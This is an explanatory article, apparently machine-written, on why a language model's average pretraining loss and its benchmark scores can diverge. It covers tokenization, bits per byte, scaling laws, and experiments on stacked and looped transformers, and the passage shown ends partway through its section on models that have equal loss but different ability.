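# Average language-model loss and task scores: why they come apart, and whether the gains lie in hard-to-predict text

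## What average loss and task scores measure

A language model is a program that takes in a passage and gives a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build chatbots and coding agents on these models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Post-training then trains it to answer questions and carry out tasks. The standard measure of progress in pretraining is the average loss, a number for how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Users care more about which problems a model can solve, and researchers measure that with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers.

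Loss and benchmark scores usually improve together, but not always. Two models with nearly the same loss can get very different scores, and scores can keep rising while loss hardly changes. One proposed explanation is that the improvement is in the small share of text that is hard to predict, so it barely changes the average over all text. The question became more important in practice in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers use loss as a shared measure for their safety standards.

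### From next-token prediction to average loss

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of many thousands of entries. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. Pretraining starts from random settings. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the training program then adjusts the model to make the actual next token more likely.

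The loss on one token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Average loss is the mean of this over all T tokens of a text:

L = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A token to which the model assigned probability 1 has a loss of 0, one at 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and one at 0.01 has a loss of 4.61. These values are in nats, the unit for the natural logarithm. Base 2 gives bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. "Cross-entropy" and "log-perplexity" are other names for the average loss. Researchers compute it on validation text, which they keep out of training so that a model cannot do well by memorising it.

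In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model is given "I" and predicts the other three words, each of which is one token. The probabilities are invented.

| Token | Probability | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| really | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| chocolate | 0.04 | 3.219 |
| Average | | 1.609 |

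Two thirds of the total loss comes from "chocolate", the hardest of the three words to predict. A different model that gave each word a probability of 0.2 would have the same average loss, 1.609, even though it would give "chocolate" five times the probability that the first model did and give the two easier words much lower probabilities.

The base-2 loss on a token is also the smallest number of bits that can encode it for someone who has the same model. Greene notes that for a long text, practical coding methods come within a couple of bits of the total loss. A model that predicts text better can therefore compress it better, which is why Pachocki treats training a predictor and training a compressor as equivalent.

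### Perplexity, bits per byte and fair comparison

Perplexity is the exponential of average loss, exp(L). In the example it is exp(1.609) = 5, so on average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing evenly among five tokens. Bits per byte spreads the loss over the bytes of the text instead of its tokens; in plain English text a letter or a space takes one byte. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

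bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × L ÷ ln 2

The three words, each with the space before it, take up 22 bytes, so the example comes to (3 ÷ 22) × 1.609 ÷ 0.693, or about 0.317 bits per byte.

Bits per byte is useful because average loss and perplexity can change with the tokenizer even when the model predicts the text no better. Suppose another tokenizer splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", and the model gives "choc" a probability of 0.04 and "olate", which is then obvious, a probability of almost 1. The total loss is the same as before, but it is now averaged over four tokens, so average loss drops to 1.207 and perplexity to 3.3. Bits per byte stays at 0.317. *Apples to Apples* (2026) describes an extreme case, a language in a script that was absent from the model's training data. The tokenizer breaks such text into very small units, down to single bytes, and the longer sequence lowers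 perplexity even though the model has not learned the language.

Bits per token and bits per byte are easy to confuse. In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026), which compares ways to split text, one model's loss was 3.198 bits per token, or about 0.977 bits per byte. The researchers list reporting bits per token as bits per byte among the errors they caught in their own work.

Bits per byte fixes most of the problem, but not all of it. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) considers untrained models that spread their probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens. The loss per token is then ln V, which is lowest for the smallest vocabulary. When loss is measured in bits per byte, a larger vocabulary reduces the number of tokens but raises the loss on each, and these effects do not cancel. On English web text, bits per byte was lowest with a vocabulary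 of about 24,000 tokens, and on Russian with one of about 117,000. This advantage comes from the tokenizer, whose vocabulary already reflects which strings are common. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric can remove it while still ranking the true distribution strictly best and giving equal predictions equal scores.

The choice of text matters at least as much. The model with 0.977 bits per byte overall needed only 0.600 on computer code, but 0.843 on the same kind of code in stretches far longer than any it had trained on. A loss figure is nearly meaningless without the text, tokenizer and context length used to measure it. A model also has an advantage when its training text resembles the validation text. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared models trained on text collections from different years by their benchmark scores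 rather than their loss on a fixed dataset, even though the scores were noisier.

In practice, the ranking of models by loss may vary less across texts than the loss values do. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 publicly downloadable systems on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, correcting for the tokenizer. Losses on the three mixes correlated strongly, but losses on individual datasets correlated less consistently.

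### The scaling law and three meanings of "plateau"

Within one family of models, on one validation text, loss falls in a regular way as developers put in more resources. The usual formula is

L(a) = k·a^(−α) + E

where a is the amount of a resource, such as computing power or training data, and k and α are constants that researchers estimate from a series of training runs. E is the irreducible loss. Text is partly unpredictable: no model, however good, can know which phone number a stranger is about to write down. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, and k·a^(−α) is the part that better models can remove.

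The formula predicts loss well. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They used small runs to predict the loss of one that took 300 times as much computing. However, E is estimated from a fitted curve, not observed directly, and it differs from one validation text to the next.

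When people say pretraining has plateaued, they may mean that the loss is nearing E, the irreducible loss. In that case, even a much larger training budget would barely lower the loss on that text.

The loss curve may also be falling slowly because each further gain needs many times more compute. With illustrative values of E = 1.5, a removable part of 1.0 at the start, and α = 0.1, the loss begins at 2.50. It falls to 2.29 with ten times the compute, 2.13 with a hundred times, and 2.00 with a thousand times. A chart of these losses against compute looks nearly flat, yet half of the removable loss remains after a thousandfold increase.

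The third meaning is that loss stays flat across a company's successive products. A company can release several products on one base model, or on base models of similar quality, and improve them by post-training alone. Loss plotted against release date is then flat because nobody has trained a better predictor, but this isn't evidence that a better one is impossible. OpenAI's record looks like an example. According to a blog post, Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), its base models changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes this to the company's failure to scale up pretraining for two years. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss on the same validation text then began to fall about seven times faster.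 It could not have done so if it had already been close to E.

### Kinds of task score

A task score measures downstream performance, which is how well a model does on a benchmark outside its training objective. How the score relates to the model's probabilities depends on the kind of test.

Multiple-choice scores stay closest to the model's probabilities, because the model doesn't have to write anything. Schaeffer and Koyejo give the example of a question that asks which equipment keeps mould spores out of the lungs, with goggles, a breathing mask, gloves and a lead apron as the options. In one method, the prompt lists the options under letters, and the testing program checks which letter the model gives the highest probability. In the other, the prompt contains only the question, and the program compares the probabilities of the full text of the four answers, sometimes per character so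 that long answers aren't penalized for their length.

A model's task score can depend heavily on whether it is scored on the wording of the answers or on lettered options. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, tested several models both ways on a set of school science questions. Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% on answer wording and 81.3% with lettered options. GPT-NeoX-20B did better on answer wording, scoring 38.0% compared with 26.6% with lettered options. Each model's loss on ordinary text was the same under both methods.

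Guessing also inflates these scores. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, correct for it by rescaling accuracy Q to (Q − Q_random) ÷ (1 − Q_random). With four answer options, a raw accuracy of 62.5% becomes 50%. They also point out that accuracy, unlike loss, has a known limit of 100%, or slightly less where a benchmark contains faulty questions, so their formula for it has no counterpart to E.

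In exact-match tests, the model writes an answer and a program compares it with the reference, such as the final number in a school maths problem. The model can lose all credit for one wrong step, however probable the rest of the solution was. The program can also mark a correct answer wrong because it is in an unexpected form. Biderman and colleagues regard this as the central difficulty of the field, since the best tools for recognising that two phrasings mean the same thing are the models being tested.

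Other benchmarks allow many attempts per problem. In programming tests, pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes the checks. A model that solves a given problem 5% of the time has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 independent attempts. These scores measure coverage, meaning how often good answers are probable enough to turn up within the allowed attempts. Krajewski and colleagues found that extra attempts helped more when the model had been trained with more compute.

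Any single benchmark eventually becomes too easy to tell strong models apart, so researchers also build combined indices. The research group Epoch AI fits its Epoch Capabilities Index to results from many tests at once; one version drew on 1,123 results from 147 models on 39 benchmarks. The formula is

performance(m, b) = σ(α_b · [C_m − D_b])

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability (unrelated to the α of the scaling law), and σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 had a capability of about 126 on this scale. It scored 92% on a set of school maths problems, which left little room to measure further improvement, and 1% on a much harder competition set. GPT-5, at 150, scored 87%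 on the competition set.

### Base models and post-trained models

A model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, continues text, and loss measures how well it does so. Post-training is everything that follows, including further training on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and the training program makes the rewarded ones more likely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches a model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. According to Raschka, pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

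Many comparisons of loss with task scores use the base model's loss but the finished product's scores. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A gap in scores between two base models with equal loss would need some other explanation.

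Four views of how loss relates to ability are in play, and a person can hold more than one of them:

- Loss tracks ability, so a model that predicts text better will in general also do better on tasks.
- Equal loss can hide different ability, because models can reach the same average in different ways.
- Progress sits in a small, hard part of the text, and the average dilutes it with a mass of easy tokens.
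- Post-training adds abilities that the loss of the base model cannot show.

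## The case that lower loss means a more capable model

### From prediction to ability

Text records what people know and how they reason, so some tokens are predictable only to a reader who knows the same facts or can follow the same steps. Suppose a passage contains "17 × 24 = 408", with the answer as a single token. A model that cannot multiply may still predict that a three-digit number comes next. If it gives each of 100 plausible numbers a probability of 0.01, its loss on the answer is 4.61 nats. A model that can multiply might give 408 a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11 nats. Memorising the product would also work, but only for products in the training text, and researchers measure loss on text the model has not seen. Loss on new text can keep falling only if the model learns more of the knowledge and reasoning that made the text predictable.

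An older version of the argument treats compression and intelligence as fundamentally equivalent, a view that some researchers have long held, as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. A program can shorten a text only by exploiting regularities in it, and many of the regularities in human writing come from grammar, facts and logic. Lower loss means a shorter code, so a model with lower loss exploits more of these regularities. Huang and colleagues explain that a model can't get around this by storing the text, because a strict count includes the size of the model, which is needed to decode the text. That size becomes negligible when the model compresses a much larger body of text. Pachocki's proposal to use loss as a shared measure relies on the same link between prediction and ability.

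The argument is most convincing for a perfect predictor, which must have all the knowledge that the text reflects. Real models are imperfect, and they can lower their average loss in many ways, such as learning to multiply or learning that every article on some website ends with the same copyright notice. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a model's chance of giving the right answer to a question depends only on its loss on that answer. Average loss covers every token of every document, and there is no mathematical reason that the two losses must fall together. The argument therefore needs evidence that they do, and in the same way for different models.

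### Equal loss, equal scores

Du and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. In one experiment they trained 28 models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. They plotted each model's final loss against its scores on 12 tasks, which included trivia, reading comprehension, exam questions and school maths problems in both languages. Models with similar loss mostly had similar scores, whether they were small and trained for long or large and trained briefly. On four of the tasks this is weak evidence, because all the models scored about as well as guessing.

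A second experiment tracked three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, through longer training runs of up to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers tested a saved copy of each model, called a checkpoint, about every 43 billion tokens. At equal loss, the three sizes again had indistinguishable scores. The Pearson correlation between loss and score was between −0.96 and −0.99 on the eight tasks where scores rose from the start, and between −0.83 and −0.90 on the other four. A correlation of −1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a falling straight line.

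High correlations within a training run are weak evidence alone. Loss falls and scores rise during training, so the two would correlate even if they were barely related. The overlap between the three sizes is more informative, because a large model reaches a given loss after less training than a small one. Du and colleagues also read losses and scores off published charts for Meta's LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters. The scores of these models at a given loss overlapped too, except that the largest model scored below the smaller ones during the first tenth of its training. Smoothing in the published charts may explain the exception, but the checkpoints needed to test this were unavailable.

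### Thresholds and smooth averages

The four tasks with weaker correlations were exam questions and maths problems, each in English and Chinese. In the three long runs, scores on all four stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. Accuracy on the English exam questions, which have four options, stayed near 25% until then.

Accuracy could have hidden gradual improvement because it counts each answer only as right or wrong, so Du and colleagues repeated the test on the exam questions with two continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, improved earlier. But before the threshold it was no better than 0.75, the score of a model that always gives each of four options a probability of 0.25.

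On this basis they define an ability as emergent if it is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. The definition can be combined with the scaling law from the previous section. If an ability appears at a loss of η, the amount of compute needed to reach it is

a = (k ÷ (η − E))^(1/α)

With the illustrative values used there (E = 1.5, k = 1.0, α = 0.1), loss reaches 2.2 at about 35 times the starting compute and 2.1 at about 165 times. A small difference in loss can therefore separate a model that has an ability from one that lacks it, and can take much more compute to achieve. Thresholds fit the view that loss tracks ability, but they make forecasting harder because the scores of models with loss above the threshold can't be used to predict scores below it. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this mixture of text and this tokenizer.

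Averages over many tasks behave more smoothly. Gadre and colleagues used their 104 models to relate loss to average error, the share of questions a model gets wrong, over 17 tasks. Their formula is

Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL)

Here ε is the error of a very poor model, and k and γ are constants fitted separately for each training set. Because of the exponential, a given reduction in loss lowers the error more when the loss is already low. If γ is 1, reducing the loss by 0.1 lowers the error about 1.65 times as much from a starting loss of 2.0 as from 2.5. Scores can therefore rise quickly while the loss curve looks almost flat, even if loss tracks ability perfectly.

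To test the formula, Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error of models with 6.9 billion parameters from experiments that used a twentieth of the compute. Across three training sets, the predictions were off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% of the true error. Predictions for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, they were off by 26%, 80% and 82%.

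The best of these results is also fragile. When the researchers left a model with 1.4 billion parameters out of the fit, the error grew from 0.05% to 10.64%. They also chose the 17 tasks because at least one small model already scored 10 points above chance on each, which excludes most tasks with a late threshold. However, they report that adding tasks near chance did not overturn the result.

### Public models from different developers

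Huang and colleagues asked whether the relation also holds across models with different training data and tokenizers. They measured the bits per character, a measure similar to bits per byte, of 31 public base models on text recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on it. They used web pages for knowledge and common sense, mostly Python code for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning. They took the task scores from twelve benchmarks.

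Average scores fell close to a straight line when plotted against average bits per character. The correlation was −0.93 overall and about −0.95 within each of the three areas. Scores typically differed from the line by 3.1 percentage points, which is small given that rewording a prompt can change a benchmark score by several points.

Correlations were much weaker when the text did not match the task, as when the researchers compared maths scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code. They excluded Alibaba's Qwen models from the maths fit after finding signs that these models had trained on benchmark questions. DeepSeek's coding models consistently scored higher than the fit predicted. The researchers suspected that these models had trained on private data resembling the tests, but could not confirm it.

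In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found no clear correlation between bits per character and scores when they ran newer coding models on the Python tests that Huang and colleagues had used. They then built a broader set of tests, in which models also had to explain and repair code and work in several programming languages. Before testing, they briefly trained each model on at most 4,995 examples so that it would present its answers in the right format. With both changes, bits per character correlated strongly with the logarithm of the score (−0.956).

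A straight line on a logarithmic scale means the score grows exponentially as loss falls, the same general shape that Gadre and colleagues found. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier straight line was a short stretch of this curve. But they chose the logarithm after comparing how well different curves fitted, so the exact shape is less certain than the finding that models with lower loss score higher.

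Huang and colleagues call the relation a universal principle, which goes further than their evidence. Their models differed in many ways at once, and most developers train on broadly similar mixtures of web text, code and books, so comparing the models can't show what would happen if only the training data changed.

### Training data sets the curve

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) changed one thing at a time. They trained Llama and Mamba models with about 420 million parameters each. Llama is a transformer, the standard architecture, while Mamba carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier token. They trained each model on one of three text collections: FineWeb-Edu, which contains web pages selected for educational value; C4, a cleaned collection of general web pages; or a version of the Pile, a mixed collection,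 without its copyrighted parts. Including smaller and larger versions and models from other developers, they had more than 6,000 checkpoints.

For each checkpoint they compared the loss on validation text with the loss on the correct answers to nine sets of multiple-choice questions. One curve described most cases well:

L_task = K·(L_val − E_val)^κ + E_task

The two E terms are the irreducible losses, and K and κ are fitted constants. If new checkpoints stayed on the old curve after a change in training, the change had not altered the relationship between validation loss and task loss. Changing the model size, context length or optimizer settings did not move the curve, a new tokenizer or architecture moved it only slightly, and new training data moved it a lot.

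The table gives results for models of about 420 million parameters after training on roughly 8 billion tokens. The averages cover five validation texts and five of the tasks, and the last column shows results on MMLU, a large set of exam questions.

| Training text | Architecture | Average validation loss | Average task loss | Loss on MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
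| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average validation loss, 3.58, but their task losses differ by 0.74. Most of that gap comes from the exam questions; the C4 model did slightly better on HellaSwag and a test of everyday physical reasoning. The models trained on the Pile have the lowest validation loss, yet their task loss is far higher than that of the FineWeb-Edu models. When trained on the same text, Llama and Mamba differ in average task loss by at most 0.16.

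These are losses on answers, not benchmark scores. A model can assign more probability to the correct option than before and still rank a wrong one higher. Mamba trained on FineWeb-Edu never beat chance on a set of difficult science questions, although its loss on the correct answers followed the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found one group of public models off the expected curve. This may be because these models use the same table of numbers to read tokens and to predict them, but nobody has tested that.

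Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, named the pattern "perplexity-capability correspondence", meaning that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same perplexity. In their account, the data determines a curve for each task, a model's loss determines its place on the curve, and the scaling law determines the resources needed to get there. They largely take the principle from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, but their experiments extend it from loss on answers to accuracy. They trained models with about 4 to 268 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu, choosing the training settings, and in some cases the architectures, at random. On each of six multiple-choice benchmarks, models with equal loss had similar accuracy.

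They used the principle to test whether a transformer should rescale its internal values before or after each main layer, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. They trained more than 1,500 models at three sizes, up to 134 million parameters. Accuracy followed the same trend against loss for both designs, so they could compare the designs by loss alone. The results favoured rescaling before each layer, which is now the usual practice.

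The evidence that models with equal loss have equal accuracy consists of charts, with no numerical measure of fit. Models this small can also do only easy tasks, so the experiments could not test whether equal loss brings equal skill at hard ones. Even if equal loss does bring equal accuracy, it doesn't follow that lower loss means more ability. Lourie and colleagues point out that a task's accuracy can change unpredictably as loss falls, and may even drop. If it drops, models with equal loss would still score the same, but a model with lower loss would score worse. Two of them and another colleague had earlier found that only a minority of tasks may scale predictably.

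### Repetition, paraphrase and averaging

Developers who run short of new text can train on the same text several times or have another model reword it. Either could break the link between loss and ability. Repetition might encourage memorisation, while rewording text as questions and answers might prepare a model for benchmarks more than for ordinary text.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tested both methods on models with 14 to 600 million parameters. Each run started from between 30 million and 30 billion tokens of one collection. Some runs repeated the text, up to 64 passes in all. Others added as many as 16 paraphrases of each document, written by a small language model as questions, lists of frequently asked questions, tables or maths problems. The main purpose was to estimate how much a repeated or paraphrased token is worth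 compared with a new one. They wrote this into the scaling law as

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + η·D′)^β

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of new tokens and D′ the number of repeated or paraphrased ones. In this formula η is the worth of each extra token, from 0 for useless to 1 for as good as new, and has nothing to do with the ability threshold above.

They then compared validation loss with task performance. They measured accuracy on five reading and common-sense benchmarks. They measured bits per byte on the reference answers for harder tasks, such as maths problems and programming, where models this small score near chance. On every task, the runs fell on a single curve regardless of model size or training method. Qin and colleagues conclude that validation loss is a "sufficient statistic" for these abilities, meaning that once a model's loss is known, knowing how it was trained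 doesn't help predict its scores.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from charts. The paper gives precise error figures for its loss predictions, but none for how closely the task scores follow the curve, so it is unclear how large a difference between the methods could go unseen in the charts. The result is still useful because it loosens the condition that the data must be the same. All the paraphrases came from documents in the original collection, and rewording them didn't visibly change the curve, but text from a different source might.

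Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked at whether choosing training methods by loss alone also improves scores. Using only 200 million tokens of web text, they searched for the lowest validation loss they could reach with unlimited compute. The two changes that helped most were much stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small, and ensembling, which combines the predictions of several separately trained models. Their best ensemble outperformed their best model without the stronger weight decay by 9% on average across three benchmarks, none of which had guided the search. In a separate test on mathematical text, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens did better than a model given standard training on 73 billion.

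This supports using loss to choose between methods. It is weaker evidence about models with equal loss, because the models compared had different losses and other researchers have found exceptions at equal loss, involving both architecture and weight decay.

### The claim in exact form

The evidence supports the view that lower loss means a more capable model for base models that were trained on the same data and are compared by their average score over many tasks. Such models have roughly equal average scores when their losses are equal, and the model with lower loss usually scores higher.

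The first condition excludes chatbots and coding agents that have been through post-training. Huang and colleagues left these out because a model trained to answer questions no longer predicts arbitrary text well. They considered it an open question how closely a base model's loss predicts the scores of the product built on it.

Because the view concerns average scores, it doesn't imply that models with equal loss will do equally well on any particular task, and it can't be used to predict when a new ability will appear. The tasks in these experiments are also much narrower than what people now use models for. Most are short questions, and Huang and colleagues limited every model to 1,900 tokens of context. None of the experiments tested whether models with lower loss are better at carrying out a software project that takes a person a day. The most carefully controlled experiments used models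 with well under a billion parameters.

The requirement of equal data is the most restrictive in practice. It rules out simple comparisons between companies, whose training data differ, and between a company's older and newer models if the data changed in between. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend their method for research that improves the model, and warn against relying on it for research that improves the data. But if Patel and Han are right that most recent progress in pretraining has come from better data, the changes that have mattered most don't meet the requirement.

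## The case that models with equal loss can differ in ability

### How one loss fits many models

Two models with the same average loss can make different predictions, like the two in the chocolate example. One might be better at predicting mathematics and the other at predicting names, and their task scores would differ too. Two models can also make the same predictions by different internal methods. One might predict the next bracket by counting the brackets still open, while the other has memorised many bracket patterns. If both methods work on the validation text, the loss is the same, but a task that requires counting should be easier to teach to the model that already counts.

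If two models gave identical probabilities to every possible text, they would get identical benchmark scores, because a score depends only on a model's output. Any internal differences could affect their scores only after further training. So it matters whether researchers score a model before or after fine-tuning.

A model with a billion parameters can reach a given loss with a vast number of different combinations of parameter values. Which combination training reaches depends on the architecture, the optimizer (the rule that turns prediction errors into parameter updates) and training choices such as the learning rate, which controls the size of the updates. Researchers call the tendency to reach some combinations rather than others implicit bias, or inductive bias.

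### Artificial languages with a known minimum loss

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, tested for implicit bias in models they could be sure had equal loss. Nobody knows the irreducible loss of ordinary text, so they generated text from three sources whose probabilities they could calculate. The sources were a random grammar that builds sentences as branching trees; a process that moves between hidden states and emits a word from each; and OPT, an existing language model, restricted to its 2,000 most common tokens. The irreducible loss for the grammar was 3.196, and the researchers trained models until their loss almost reached that value. These models predicted missing words from the text on both sides, rather than predicting the next word.

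To measure ability, they fine-tuned each model or left it unchanged and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on its internal representations, which are the numbers it computes while reading a text. For the grammar, the task was to identify the hidden category at some position in the sentence's tree.

They produced differences at nearly equal loss in three ways:

- **Longer training.** After the loss had stopped falling, accuracy still rose by 1.6% on a grammar task and 4.0% on a hidden-state task.
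- **Larger models.** Increasing the size of the model improved probe accuracy by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% on the three languages, although the loss was already close to its minimum.
- **Sabotage.** The researchers added a training objective designed to make the representations less useful without affecting the loss. The sabotaged model had a loss of 3.206, compared with 3.204 for a normal one, but its accuracy was 42.3% instead of 49.2% on one task and 83.1% instead of 89.9% on another.

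They also calculated how a lookup table would do, an imaginary model whose representations are the correct probabilities. It has the lowest possible loss, but its accuracy on the same two tasks was 39.7% and 71.2%, lower than even the sabotaged model's. Normal training had therefore put something useful into the representations beyond the predictions.

This result shows that equal loss doesn't guarantee equal usefulness, but it is weaker evidence of how large the differences are in practice. The models could reach the minimum loss only because the languages were simple, and Liu and colleagues considered that out of reach for real text at the time. Every score was also measured after some further training, even if only a classifier was trained.

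### Flatness as an explanation

A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Liu and colleagues measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter and is smaller at flatter minima.

Their explanation starts from the noise in training. The optimizer computes each update from a small random batch of text. Even a perfect predictor makes errors on each batch, so the updates never stop. Liu and colleagues assume that the settings with minimal loss form a smooth, connected surface. They prove that for small learning rates the noise then pushes the parameters θ along this surface according to

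dθ/dt = −¼ · ∇ Tr H(θ)

where H is the Hessian and the gradient ∇ is taken along the surface. The model therefore becomes flatter while its loss stays the same, which would explain why longer training helped. Larger models fit the account as well. A large network can imitate any smaller one, so the flattest minimum available to it is at least as flat.

The measurements agreed with this. On the grammar, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 as models grew, while probe accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. The sabotaged model had a trace of 19.3, compared with 8.0 for the normal one.

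Liu and colleagues prove that a flat minimum helps with new tasks in one very simple case. Each string has equal numbers of left and right brackets, and one bracket is hidden. A small transformer can recover the hidden bracket by counting, which takes two artificial neurons, or by combining many random neurons whose outputs partly cancel. The cancellation makes the loss more sensitive to changes in the parameters, so the flattest solution is the one that counts. That solution also carries over to a new task, measuring the imbalance in any string of brackets. They have no proof for ordinary language.

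Flatness also fails to predict task performance reliably in at least one neighbouring field, chemical language modelling. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models with up to 204 million parameters on molecules written as strings of symbols, then tested them on 36 tasks, such as predicting chemical properties. Loss fell steadily during training, but on 26 of the tasks linear-probe results tended to get worse as it fell. The trace of the Hessian, a measure of flatness, didn't reliably predict performance either. Because the models were trained on molecules, this doesn't refute the flatness explanation for language, but it does mean that flatness can't be a general substitute for testing the model.

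### Growing a model by copying layers

The first strong evidence from models trained on real text came from work on reducing training compute. A transformer processes text through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. In *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning*, Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2024) started with a shallow model and made it deeper in stages, each time copying a block of layers from the middle. They trained these stacked models and standard ones on the same 500 billion tokens in the same order. The finished models had the same architecture, and stacking made training 16% to 26% faster in the runs shown here.

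| Parameters | Training | Validation loss | Questions from memory (%) | Questions on a given passage (%) | Maths word problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Standard | 1.996 | 13.2 | 33.3 | 23.5 |
| 1 billion | Stacked | 1.999 | 12.5 | 34.8 | 33.3 |
| 2 billion | Standard | 1.926 | 15.2 | 39.1 | 27.1 |
| 2 billion | Stacked | 1.929 | 15.7 | 40.2 | 38.2 |
| 8 billion | Standard | 1.841 | 21.1 | 39.6 | 34.9 |
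| 8 billion | Stacked | 1.844 | 21.8 | 40.0 | 43.1 |

The stacked models had slightly higher losses but scored 8 to 11 percentage points better on maths word problems when an external calculator did the arithmetic. Without the calculator, the gap was 7.1 points for the 2-billion-parameter models and 5.6 for the largest.

The benefit depended on which layers were copied. An older method that copies the last layers gave a loss of 1.945 and a maths score of 24.5% at 2 billion parameters, both worse than with standard training. Growing a model in stages is therefore not enough to produce the benefit.

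Some of the advantage appeared only after fine-tuning. On GSM8K, a harder set of school maths problems, both 2-billion-parameter models scored 3.0% with only a few worked examples in the prompt. After fine-tuning, the standard model scored 5.3% and the stacked model 10.4%.

### Running the same layers again

The copied blocks in a stacked model stayed similar to one another throughout training. The researchers suspected that this similarity caused the benefit, so several of them tested a more extreme version in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024). They trained looped transformers, which send the text through the same layers several times. Twelve layers run twice take as much computing as 24 separate layers but have only about half the parameters.

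All the models in the next table were trained on 250 billion tokens of the Pile. The reasoning puzzles are very short, such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?".

| Model | Perplexity | Questions from memory (%) | Questions on a given passage (%) | Maths word problems (%) | Reasoning puzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
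| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 24 layers, trained to be similar | 7.38 | 12.5 | 36.2 | 36.4 | 57.2 |

A model that ran 12 layers twice predicted text less well than a model with 24 separate layers, but did better on maths and puzzles. A model that ran four layers six times had by far the worst perplexity of the looped models shown, but beat the 24-layer model on the puzzles by more than 9 points.

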